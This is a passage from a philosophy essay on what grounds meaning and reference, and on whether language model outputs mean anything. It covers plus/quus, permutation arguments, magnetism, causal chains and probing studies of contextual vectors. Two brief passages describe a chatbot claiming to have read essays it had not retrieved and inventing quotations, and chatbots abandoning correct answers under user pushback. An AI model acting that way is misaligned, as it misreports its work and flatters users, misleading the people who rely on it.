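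In his dissertation, *Three Views of Language & the Mind* (2003), Speaks proposed that beliefs get their content from what people perceive and how they are disposed to act, including how they are disposed to use meaningful sentences. He acknowledged that this threatens to be circular. If beliefs depend on what sentences mean, something other than those beliefs has to give the sentences their meaning.

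### Plus and quus

All these positions leave some content unexplained, whether it belongs to intentions, perceptions or sentences. A complete explanation would have to end in facts that have no content. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that no such facts could be enough.

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

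- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done is consistent with both functions, since 12 plus 30 and 12 quus 30 are both 42. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 now to keep using the word as she did before. What fact about her shows that she meant plus?

She might recall a rule she learned, such as counting out two piles of marbles and then counting them all together. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small piles. She might also say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But she has no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and she may be disposed to forget to carry when she is tired. To say which of her dispositions lead to mistakes, we would already have to know which function she meant.

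Jones (2011) describes the sceptic's conclusion as a paradox. If there are no facts about what anyone means by any expression, the sentence that states this conclusion is meaningless and can't be true. So the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but this doesn't show which fact the sceptic has missed. Jones adds that Kripke took the normativity of meaning as a reason to reject any naturalistic theory in advance. What the woman meant by "plus" determines what she ought to answer, but facts about her brain or habits seem to determine only what she will answer.

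Grounding linguistic meaning in intentional states doesn't help here, because a theory on which "plus" means addition because speakers intend to add still has to explain what makes this an intention to add rather than to quadd.

### Three objects and six interpretations

Putnam's permutation argument generalises the swap of Peano and Gödel to raise a similar problem about reference. According to Kawczyński's summary in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* (2026), a theory that satisfies every available constraint still has many models, which systematically assign different referents to its words.

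Suppose, for example, that a language is about only three things, Peano, Gödel and Turin. Let π be the function that takes Peano to Gödel, Gödel to Turin, and Turin to Peano. We construct a new interpretation by replacing everything in the old one with whatever π takes it to.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Peano" | Peano | Gödel |
| "Gödel" | Gödel | Turin |
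| "Turin" | Turin | Peano |
| "is a mathematician" | true of Peano and Gödel | true of Gödel and Turin |
| "is a city" | true of Turin | true of Peano |
| "worked in" | true of Peano and Turin, in that order | true of Gödel and Peano, in that order |

"Peano worked in Turin" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is also true on the new one, because "Peano" refers to Gödel, "Turin" refers to Peano, and "worked in" is true of Gödel and Peano in that order. "Turin is a mathematician" is false on both interpretations.

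No sentence in the language changes its truth value. As in the swap, the changes to the names and the predicates cancel out. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to. "Something is a city" stays true because π reaches every object, so if the old predicate was true of something, the new one is too.

Three objects can be permuted in 3! = 6 ways. One of these leaves every object in place, so the ordinary interpretation has five alternatives. With ten named objects, there are 10! − 1 = 3,628,799 alternative interpretations. If we also apply π in each of the other possible situations, each sentence can keep its truth conditions as well as its truth value.

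An obvious reply is that "Peano" refers to Peano because of the causal chain that leads back to him. Putnam answered that the causal theory is just more theory, because a permutation can reinterpret its sentences too, including the words "causes" and "refers". Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that if the causal theory is correct, causation itself constrains the interpretation, whatever the word "causation" might mean on Putnam's alternative interpretations. On Lewis's view, the causal theorist isn't just adding another sentence for the interpretation to make true.

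Lewis seems right about this, but the reply shows only that something outside the theory could fix reference. A causal chain can't fix it alone, since it leads back to Peano's face and skin as well as to Peano. And if an intention singles out Peano, one can ask why that intention isn't about Gödel, as it would be under some permuted interpretation of the speaker's thoughts.

### Reference magnets

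Lewis's own answer was reference magnetism, which favours the most natural of the interpretations that fit what speakers say and do. Kawczyński explains that things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and that natural properties have causal powers and appear in the fundamental laws of science. Being gold is more natural than being either gold or pyrites, because all gold has the same atomic structure, which pyrites lacks.

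In the example with three objects, the new interpretation makes "is a mathematician" true of a logician and a city, which have little in common. If we only swapped Peano and Gödel, the predicate might still be true of the same things, since both were mathematicians. But "Peano is a mathematician" would then be true in situations where Gödel is a mathematician, which doesn't fit how people use the sentence. To preserve the sentence's truth conditions, we would again have to make the predicate stand for a contrived property. So naturalness and use together rule out an interpretation that neither would rule out alone.

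Lewis also used naturalness against the sceptic about "plus", arguing that addition is more natural than quaddition. If this works for thoughts as well as words, content has a ground that has no content itself, because naturalness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Gold, for example, would have its atomic structure even if nobody had ever thought about it.

Naturalness is hard to explain. Lewis took it as primitive, and Kawczyński reports that Scott Soames thinks appealing to it risks circularity, because natural properties would be the ones that attract reference, and would attract it because they are natural. Michela Massimi adds that scientists in different fields have good reasons to count different properties as natural. Addition is a particularly awkward case because it has no causal powers. One can say that it has a simpler definition than quaddition, but how simple a definition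 is depends on which notions one starts with.

### Magnetism against Millikan

Theodore Sider has argued that metasemantic theories need a further level above them, called metametasemantics, because each theory leaves several interpretations open. Kawczyński compares Lewis's and Millikan's theories as candidates for this level. He requires a candidate to eliminate indeterminacy completely and to anchor language in nonlinguistic facts. It should also help us choose between metasemantic theories and, ideally, let different theories apply to different parts of language.

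In his view, magnetism eliminates indeterminacy easily, but its notion of naturalness is too vague to support one naturalistic metasemantic theory over another. Millikan's biosemantics does slightly better because it can draw on evolutionary biology.

Biosemantics has an indeterminacy problem of its own. In an example from Karen Neander, a hungry toad will try to eat any small, long object that moves lengthwise, including a strip of cardboard. Most such objects in its ancestors' environment were food. The function of the toad's visual system could be to detect food, in which case the toad is wrong about the cardboard, or to detect things that look and move like that, in which case it isn't. Jerry Fodor argued more generally that natural selection can't distinguish between features that always occur together, such as having a heart and having kidneys.

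Kawczyński grants, for the sake of argument, that this disqualifies biosemantics as a metasemantic theory, but he thinks it can still succeed one level up. There it only has to claim that some function is responsible for a meaning, without identifying that function. He says evolution itself is determinate even if our theory of it isn't.

This isn't a satisfactory answer to Fodor, whose objection doesn't depend on our ignorance. If two features have always occurred together, the facts about which animals survived may be determinate and still not favour one feature over the other. Kawczyński replies that small differences in selection eventually break such ties, but they can't do so while the features always occur together. Biosemantics has the same trouble with the three objects. Speakers would say and do the same things on either interpretation, so neither makes them more likely to survive.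 If Millikan said that people went on using "Peano" because it helped them to exchange information about Peano, she would be identifying a particular function, which Kawczyński says the theory doesn't have to do at this level.

He concedes that magnetism remains invaluable where functions are irrelevant, as in mathematics. That includes "plus", where naturalness is hardest to explain.

Ori Simchen objects that if a higher principle determines the right interpretation, it doesn't matter which metasemantic theory we accept. Kawczyński rejects this objection, and it seems too strong against Lewis. Lewis uses naturalness only to choose between interpretations that fit what speakers do, so intentions, conventions and causal history can still limit the candidates.

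Intentional states may help determine which facts are metasemantic grounds. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that names depend on causal history partly because we judge that they do, and that words like "arthritis" depend on experts partly because we are disposed to accept their corrections. Kripke's and Burge's arguments might not fit the language of a community that ignored the history of its names and refused to defer to experts. If so, even a causal chain that involves no intentions would ground reference only in communities whose members have suitable judgements or dispositions. Those judgements would also have content, so some fact without content, such as naturalness or function, would still have to help determine what they are about.

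## The argument that language models' outputs mean nothing

Even if speakers' intentions help to ground what words mean, a sentence might still have a meaning when whatever produced it intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument is short:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
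2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

They make an exception for copies, such as a photocopied book, which keep the meaning of the original. The conclusion is about expression meaning, so it goes further than the claim that a model doesn't mean anything by its words. If the conclusion is true, a model's output "Peano was Italian" isn't about Peano and is neither true nor false.

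### Which bat is stuck in the window?

English has two nouns spelled "bat," one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Sita mistakes something in the window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her can see that it is the equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on that reading what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, expect most people to judge it false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means here, even though no reasonable listener would have taken her to mean the animal.

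Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which gives four readings. Most people will assume that Maya was wearing her own. But if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, they can easily take "she" to mean Sita.

"Tall" requires a comparison. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. If she says "Malik is quite tall", the sentence is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age, who average 102 to 109 centimetres, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention determines the correct reading in all these cases. If a model produced the same sentences, there would be no fact about which reading was correct.

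### From one reading to any meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a more general argument, which covers sentences without pronouns or ambiguous words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself, and infinitely many possible languages could give it one. Conventions select among these languages, but conventions differ from place to place. In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the luggage space of a car. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. They conclude that attitudes must connect every utterance with a particular set of conventions.

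But a sentence with several unresolved readings still has meaning. If neither Sita nor Maya was wearing red glasses, the sentence about them is false on all four readings. Some philosophers treat a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false on every one. A model's ambiguous outputs could have incomplete truth conditions of this kind.

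Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that without an intention to speak English, the candidate meanings for a string include every meaning it has in any possible language. No sentence is true on all of those meanings. But a model that learned from English text and answers English questions has connections with English that it doesn't have with a language nobody has ever spoken. The example of the boot shows that an intention can determine which of two varieties of English is being spoken, but it doesn't show that only an intention can.

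The general argument also conflates two claims about whose attitudes matter. If Grice or Lewis is right, "boot" has its standing meaning in Britain because of what British speakers intend or believe. It doesn't follow that a use of the word has meaning only if its producer has such attitudes. The Polish sentence that the sound engineer reads out has a meaning even though she doesn't understand it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she is copying a text, or that she at least intends to read out some Polish. Either way, the meaning of what she produces depends mostly on other people's attitudes.

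### Attitudes without words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Grice, have to account for young children, and for adults who don't think about conventions as they talk, so they allow the necessary attitudes to be implicit. An implicit attitude shows in a person's behaviour, though she may not be able to put it into words.

On their account, Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist of a system of concepts that correspond to the expressions she understands and model their meanings. She has two concepts for "bat", one of the animal and one of the equipment. An implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. If a belief that contains her concept of the animal leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she intends to communicate something about the animal, and her word refers to the animal.

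Such an intention is much easier to have than the one in Grice's analysis. It also makes the premise about models partly empirical, because researchers can look inside a model for states that distinguish the two kinds of bat and affect what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from how models work that models have no implicit attitudes of the right kind.

### What happens to "bat" inside a model

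The software that divides text into units for a model chooses them by how often sequences of characters occur, without regard to meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the model loses even the information about which units have meanings. But common short words usually get their own unit, and in many current systems the software can recover the original text exactly from the units.

A language model has to work out which sequences belong together, but so does anyone who listens to speech. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same.

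Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more specific objection about ambiguity. A model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so they think this vector can't make the model's output about one rather than the other. This is true of the vector the model starts with, but a transformer revises that vector in each layer, and its output depends on the revised versions. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a method of measurement on the fact that every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, apart from information about position, so any later difference must come from the context.

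In the type of model behind most chatbots, the revised vector for a word depends only on the text up to and including that word, as *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) explains for Llama-3.1-8B. If a text begins "A bat is stuck in the window", the vector for "bat" can't contain any information about the window. Information about which of the two senses is meant has to come from earlier text, and in a conversation with a chatbot the user's question often provides it.

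Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far these vectors move apart in GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. All three are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026. They used pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". For the two vectors **a** and **b** of the shared word, they calculated the cosine distance:

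1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In Qwen, the median distance for words with unrelated meanings was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late ones. The other two models showed a similar rise and partial fall.

A word's vectors in two sentences can also differ because the sentences differ, even if the word has the same sense in both. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama, the median distance was 0.22 for these pairs and 0.55 for words with two senses. But each control pair uses the same words in a different order, whereas the two sentences with "bear" share almost no other words, so some of the larger distance may come from the difference in vocabulary.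 A better control would compare unrelated sentences that both use "bear" for the animal. Another of their sentences begins "The bank of the river", so the model processes "bank" before any word indicates a river.

They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model produces next. They replaced a word's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other sentence and let the model continue. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next units matched those for the sentence the vector came from, which is almost inevitable because little calculation remains at that point. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. For words with unrelated meanings, the match was 66% to 79% there, compared with 23% to 34% in the early layers. So the context-dependent vectors influence the output, though they carry other information about the context as well as the word's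 sense.

These experiments concern words already in the text. When a model writes "bat" after "a", the vector at "a" leads to that choice. Scott and colleagues didn't check whether that vector distinguishes the animal from the equipment.

Other measurements gave different results. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers tried to identify a word's sense from its vector in each layer of Gemma-12B. The classifiers did worse in the middle layers, and no better in the late layers than in the early ones. This need not contradict the distance measurements, since a classifier can do well in the early layers just by recognising the word and guessing its most common sense. Marques and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mosolova and colleagues, which tried to sort uses of words into senses without labelled examples. No method did better than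 putting all the uses of a word in one group.

The behavioural evidence is clearer. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a word's sense in a sentence from those listed in WordNet, a large database of word senses. The best model was right 95.6% of the time. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers scored only 0.54 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

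The test favours the models in two ways. They choose from a list instead of working out the senses themselves. The lexicographers also reviewed only the items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, so a mistake in the answers could have gone unnoticed if the models shared it.

Models can evidently use context to tell one "bat" from another, so the objection about the starting vector fails, though this doesn't show that any vector is about flying mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, but a sceptic about the meaning of "plus" would say the same of whatever goes on in Sita's brain. They assume that her two concepts are about the two kinds of bat without explaining what makes this so. Unless they explain it, their objection counts against Sita as much as against the model.

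### Prediction and chance

Transformers can also learn from images, brain scans or protein data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude from this that a language model can't know that its vectors encode language and not, for example, the brain activity of a fish. But this flexibility is a feature of the general design, and training may still give a particular model states that track features of English. Similarly, nerve cells use electrical signals for both light and sound, yet people can still see and hear.

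They also argue that because models learn only to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistics, and any implicit intentions are intentions to predict. But the task that shapes a system doesn't determine everything the system represents. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people also have beliefs about things unrelated to reproduction, such as trains.

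A chatbot's training involves more than prediction. Stone and Stojnić describe how developers build a reward model from people's ratings of possible answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They still doubt that this gives the chatbot communicative intentions. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey a particular proposition. Its scores also reflect what raters liked on the whole, whereas Grice's speaker wants a particular audience to respond because they recognise her intention.

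The last objection is that a model's random draws can produce inconsistent answers. Sita, by contrast, can word her directions from Jackson Heights in Queens to New York University in several ways, but they all express the same belief. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite 0.7 or 0.8 as the best setting. At 0.7, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.96 and 0.04. As *T* approaches 0, the program almost always picks the most likely unit.

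An operator can therefore remove nearly all the randomness by changing one number, and it would be strange if this gave the sentences a meaning they had lacked. Inconsistent answers are some evidence that a model has no settled belief about the route, but much weaker evidence that "Jackson Heights" refers to nothing when the model outputs it.

### Meaning by pretence

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply the meaning. If an ant leaves a trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader may take it to be about the animal or the sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that the reader attributes to the trail *ersatz meaning*.

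Readers of a chatbot's output have good reasons to choose one interpretation over another. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Only the reading about the animal answers the question, and the other reading is obviously false. On this view the output has no meaning for the reader to misunderstand, but she is more likely to learn something if she takes "bat" to mean the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that she can gain knowledge this way, but they deny that she gains it by testimony and leave open how she does gain it. They rely on such knowledge themselves when they take a figure for the average height of five-year-old boys from ChatGPT.

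A chatbot is more useful than the ant's trail because its outputs, read as English, are true far more often than chance would allow, presumably because the people who wrote the training text used English to say many true things. Choosing a sensible reading can't be the whole explanation, since Sita could read the trail sensibly and still learn nothing about the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and compare the outputs to Grice's spots, which inform a doctor although nobody means anything by them. But if spots mean measles, the patient has measles, whereas people often call a chatbot's statements false.

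Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it praised essays it hadn't retrieved and attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these outputs false only if we assume they have their ordinary meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the outputs are false under the interpretation readers give them. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, but that doesn't make it wrong.

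### A slip of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić have a better argument. They agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to have a meaning. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but what she said is false, and she loses the point.

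Stone and Stojnić explain slips of the tongue by how people produce speech. The idea of a cat activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and sometimes the wrong one is selected. The selected entry determines which word she has used, and the history through which she acquired the word connects it with earlier uses. The word then has its ordinary meaning, whatever she intended. They think that language models also select words in this sense. During training, the vectors for "racket" move in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging".

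The slip is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the thought that led to the contestant's utterance was about cats. They can say that convention doesn't allow "rats" to mean cats, but they still need to explain how the word came to mean rats. They might appeal to the contestant's general intention to speak English. The example therefore shows that a word can have its ordinary meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use it, but not that it could if she had no intentions at all.

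How Sita selected the word can also explain her mistake. Her statement was false because her entry for the animal produced the word "bat", whatever her listeners thought. So the example doesn't favour intentions over selection as an explanation. The two accounts are more similar than they seem, since both rely on a connection between something inside the speaker and the word she produces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a concept that already has content, while Stone and Stojnić require only a suitable process and history.

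Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling. It refers to Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz each did to him. They argue that, under the rules of grammar, each of these relations between the clauses determines the referent. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". The sensible reading is that Bush worships Thatcher, but people tend to hear a mistaken reference to Reagan, as they would if a rule required "her" to refer to him.

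Even if such rules exist, something has to determine which relation between the clauses a speaker has used. Stone and Stojnić say the sentence about Phil has two underlying grammatical forms, one for each relation. They don't explain what would make a chatbot's output have one form rather than the other, so the problem about Sita's and Maya's glasses remains.

One reply to this argument compares chatbots to chess programs. A chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules, and a chatbot's outputs could conform to the conventions of English in the same way. So the producer of a sentence plausibly need not take part in the conventions that give the sentence its meaning. But people designed the program to play chess, and their intentions may be part of the reason its outputs count as moves.

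### Other people's intentions

Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that designers' intentions give a model's outputs meaning. He imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. A bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. His printer can display a true message about its cartridge, although it intends nothing. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's outputs can be true because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded. On his view, an exact duplicate of the program that arose by accident would not produce truths.

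Stone and Stojnić reply that a chatbot's designers don't decide what it will say. The engineers who build a printer choose the message it displays when a cartridge is low, but nobody at OpenAI decided that "those pieces" would refer to Guinzburg's essays. The bank's message also depends on a form in which the customer gave his name, and ChatGPT has no such form for Peano.

Developers' general intention that chatbots answer English questions in English might still help determine that the conventions of English apply to the outputs. It wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat an output refers to, but the model's processing of the context might. The intention doesn't have to be a designer's. If engineers built a model only to compress text, and a user later found that it could answer questions, her decision to use it for that purpose might have the same effect.

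Users' intentions could also settle some of the ambiguities. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves allow that what a speaker says can depend on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They also mention that a model's use of "tall" might rely on the user's prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the model answers "Malik is quite tall", the question establishes which Malik is meant and that he is being compared with other five-year-olds.

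But users can't supply the meaning of every word in this way. The person who asked about flying mammals may not have thought of bats until she read the answer, in which case she had no earlier intention about the word "bat". If she then decides to read it as a word for the animal, she is only giving it ersatz meaning. She might copy the sentence into a letter and mean something by it there, but that wouldn't show that it meant anything when the model produced it. If "bat" already referred to the animal in the model's answer, that was probably because of the model's own states or the text from which it learned the word.

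## Whether language models inherit meaning from the text they learn from

A language model learns the word "bat" mostly from text by people who were writing about flying mammals or sports equipment. Critics often describe such text as strings of symbols with nothing to tie them to the world, and conclude that a model can't learn from it to produce words that refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject this description because the sentences about Peano, for example, came from people who were writing about Peano and had learned his name from others. The strings therefore have histories that lead back to him, whether or not a model can detect this.

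Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Luke, a logic student, shows how little a person needs in order to refer to someone by name. Luke has read a single sentence about Peano, which says that Peano proved incompleteness in 1931. Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, but Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name. He would do so even if Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries had called them both "Georg Kreisel" and people had given them their present names later. If a model learns from the same sentence and then outputs it, its lack of contact with Peano seems no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's.

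Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to a speech community in which the name has the right history. They don't claim to settle this, but they count the fact that chatbots use language with people in fairly ordinary ways as some evidence that it does. One might also require members of a community to draw the usual inferences. For example, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still infer from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. A language model should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what it learns best.

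Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send sensible messages, including demands to be let out, and one day he sends Luke's sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he has referred to Peano. If so, a word can refer even when its user's only contact with the world is through text. But Izzy wants to get out of the chamber, so he has desires and presumably intentions too. Someone who thinks that models can't refer because they lack intentions can agree with everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about him.

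### The missing intention

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out the deferential intention that Kripke required. On Kripke's view, Luke's word refers to Peano partly because the writer of the article was referring to Peano and partly because Luke intends to use the word as the writer did. If a model has no intentions, it can meet only the first condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that deference cannot replace the intentions their own argument requires, because deferring to other speakers is itself an attitude.

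Mandelkern and Linzen deny that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that she must intend her word to refer to whatever its history in her community determines. This intention could be implicit, as it must be in a child who has never thought about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against requiring more of models than of children.

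The warning is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. If a child calls a fox a dog and changes her mind when her mother corrects her, we have some reason to think she is trying to use the word as her mother does. A chatbot also changes its answers when users correct it, sometimes even when its first answer was right. Whether this behaviour reveals an intention or only a trained pattern depends on what having an intention requires.

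Ostertag accepts that language models' outputs could refer if the models had referential intentions, or if Cappelen and Deutsch were right that names can pass from speaker to speaker without deference. But he doubts that models have such intentions. The example of Alfred the anarchist doesn't show that a speaker can refer without any intention to talk about what others were talking about.

### Water and oxygen

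Ostertag's second objection would apply even if reference didn't require the intention Kripke describes. He calls the view that a word's causal history grounds its reference "naïve externalism", and argues that it fails because causal history doesn't determine one referent rather than another.

Ostertag relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation. Lipton holds that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that a good answer cites something in the history of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Paresis is a late effect of untreated syphilis, and in Ostertag's example only one untreated patient in ten develops it. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan didn't, this difference explains why John got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis don't get it. If José had also had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis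 wouldn't explain why he got paresis and José didn't.

The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, since people on Earth have applied the word to samples of H₂O and never to XYZ. But this history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so any causal path from our use of the word to H₂O is also a path to oxygen. Adding a naming ceremony to the history wouldn't help, since oxygen was present there too.

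Ostertag tries to repair the account by suggesting that "water" may refer to H₂O because the rest of us defer to chemists, who use the word only around pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also use it to ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. If we count only what they say in scientific exchanges, we have to explain, without mentioning anyone's beliefs or abilities, how ordinary speakers defer to only those uses. Usage also varies within the laboratory. Michael Weisberg points out that a chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept water with the normal mixture of isotopes, but in an experiment sensitive to isotopes she will mean something more specific by "water".

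Ostertag is unconvinced by the reply that a good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O needn't also explain why it refers to H₂O rather than to each alternative. He seems right that once everyone knows the word also traces back to oxygen, saying that it traces back to H₂O no longer explains much.

But this argument isn't specific to language models. It is a version of the qua problem, and it applies equally to Luke, to chemists and to every other English speaker. If it showed that a model's "water" doesn't refer to H₂O, it would show the same about ours. Since our word does refer to H₂O, something besides causal contact must have selected the liquid over one of its ingredients. That may have been the interests of the people who named it or the naturalness of the kind, but either way the selection happened long before anyone built a language model.

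Someone who learns the word "water" today doesn't have to solve the problem again. Her word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen because it did for the people who taught it to her. This answer satisfies Lipton's condition. It mentions reference, but so does Kripke's account of every link in a chain after the first. Mandelkern and Linzen describe the training text as having histories "of referential use", which is more than causal contact. The same answer would work for a model if its words continue the use of the people who wrote the text. So Ostertag's second objection shows that causal contact doesn't fully ground reference, but like the first, it doesn't settle the question about models, which is whether a word can keep its reference when it passes through something that has no intention to preserve it.

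### Words that don't trace back to an object

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names and words for natural kinds. They argue that words such as "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" trace back to concepts in people's minds, not to things or events in the world, and that a theory based on causal chains therefore covers only a small part of the language.

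Some of these words may be more like "water" than they allow. A teacher could introduce "democracy" by describing ancient Athens and saying that a democracy is a state of that type. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch follows Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger in holding that examples can fix what many social words refer to, including "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. Green points out in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that "every", "if" and "might" are harder to explain this way because they don't seem to refer to anything.

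But people learn "might" from one another just as they learn "Peano", and a child who picks it up from her parents uses it with the meaning it has for them. A word must already have a meaning for a learner to inherit it, but that meaning needn't have come from contact with an object. So the point about "democracy" and "love" counts against causal theories of how words first get their meanings, but it doesn't show that a model can't inherit those meanings.

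Baggio and Murphy disagree with the idea of inheritance at a more basic level. They hold that words don't refer at all, and that people refer by using them. Luke's message and the ants' marks give a reader the same data, but the reader infers different things about where they came from. Since models have no communicative intentions, on this view nobody refers to Peano when a model outputs his name.

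They ask whether we should care about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia, and they think we obviously shouldn't. Yet this example supports the theory they are criticising. If the accidental sentences matched real ones exactly, the two models could be identical inside and produce the same outputs. A reader who didn't know where the outputs came from would react to both in the same way. So if "Peano" refers to a man in one model's outputs and to nobody in the other's, only the histories of the two training texts could explain the difference.

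The software for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and Baggio and Murphy also doubt that such fragments have the kind of history a word has. But a telegraph breaks names down even further, into dots and dashes, and a telegram about Peano is still about Peano as long as his name comes out at the other end because someone put it in.

Their point about words like "here" is more persuasive. A model could inherit the rule that "here" refers to the place of the speaker, but it is unclear which place that would be, since the computers running the model may be in a data centre far from the user. If a model outputs "It is raining here" without any indication of place, the sentence type has its usual meaning, but this token of it may have no truth value. The problem doesn't affect "Peano was Italian", which contains no such word.

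Baggio and Murphy want to keep calling outputs true or false. If "Peano" in a model's biography of him referred to nobody, "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only as readers interpreted it. They suggest that an output can be about electrons, or presumably about Peano, even though the model can't refer to them. But being about Peano isn't enough to make a sentence false. The question "Did Peano teach in Bologna?" is also about him, and it is neither true nor false. A false sentence about Peano has to misrepresent him, and it is hard to see how "Peano taught in Bologna" could do so unless "Peano" stands for him in some way.

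### Design in place of intention

Koch tries to answer the first objection without attributing any mental states to models. Kripke required an intention in order to exclude people who take over a name and give it to something else, as in his aardvark example. Koch concludes that reference requires something to keep a person's later uses of a name continuous with the uses she learned it from. An intention can do this when she first learns the name. After that she uses it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference as long as she doesn't intend to change it.

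Koch argues that a language model's design takes the place of the initial intention. Developers build models to use words as the training text uses them, and a model without intentions can't decide to use them differently. The argument depends on how developers train today's models, and Koch acknowledges that they could train a system to deviate from human usage.

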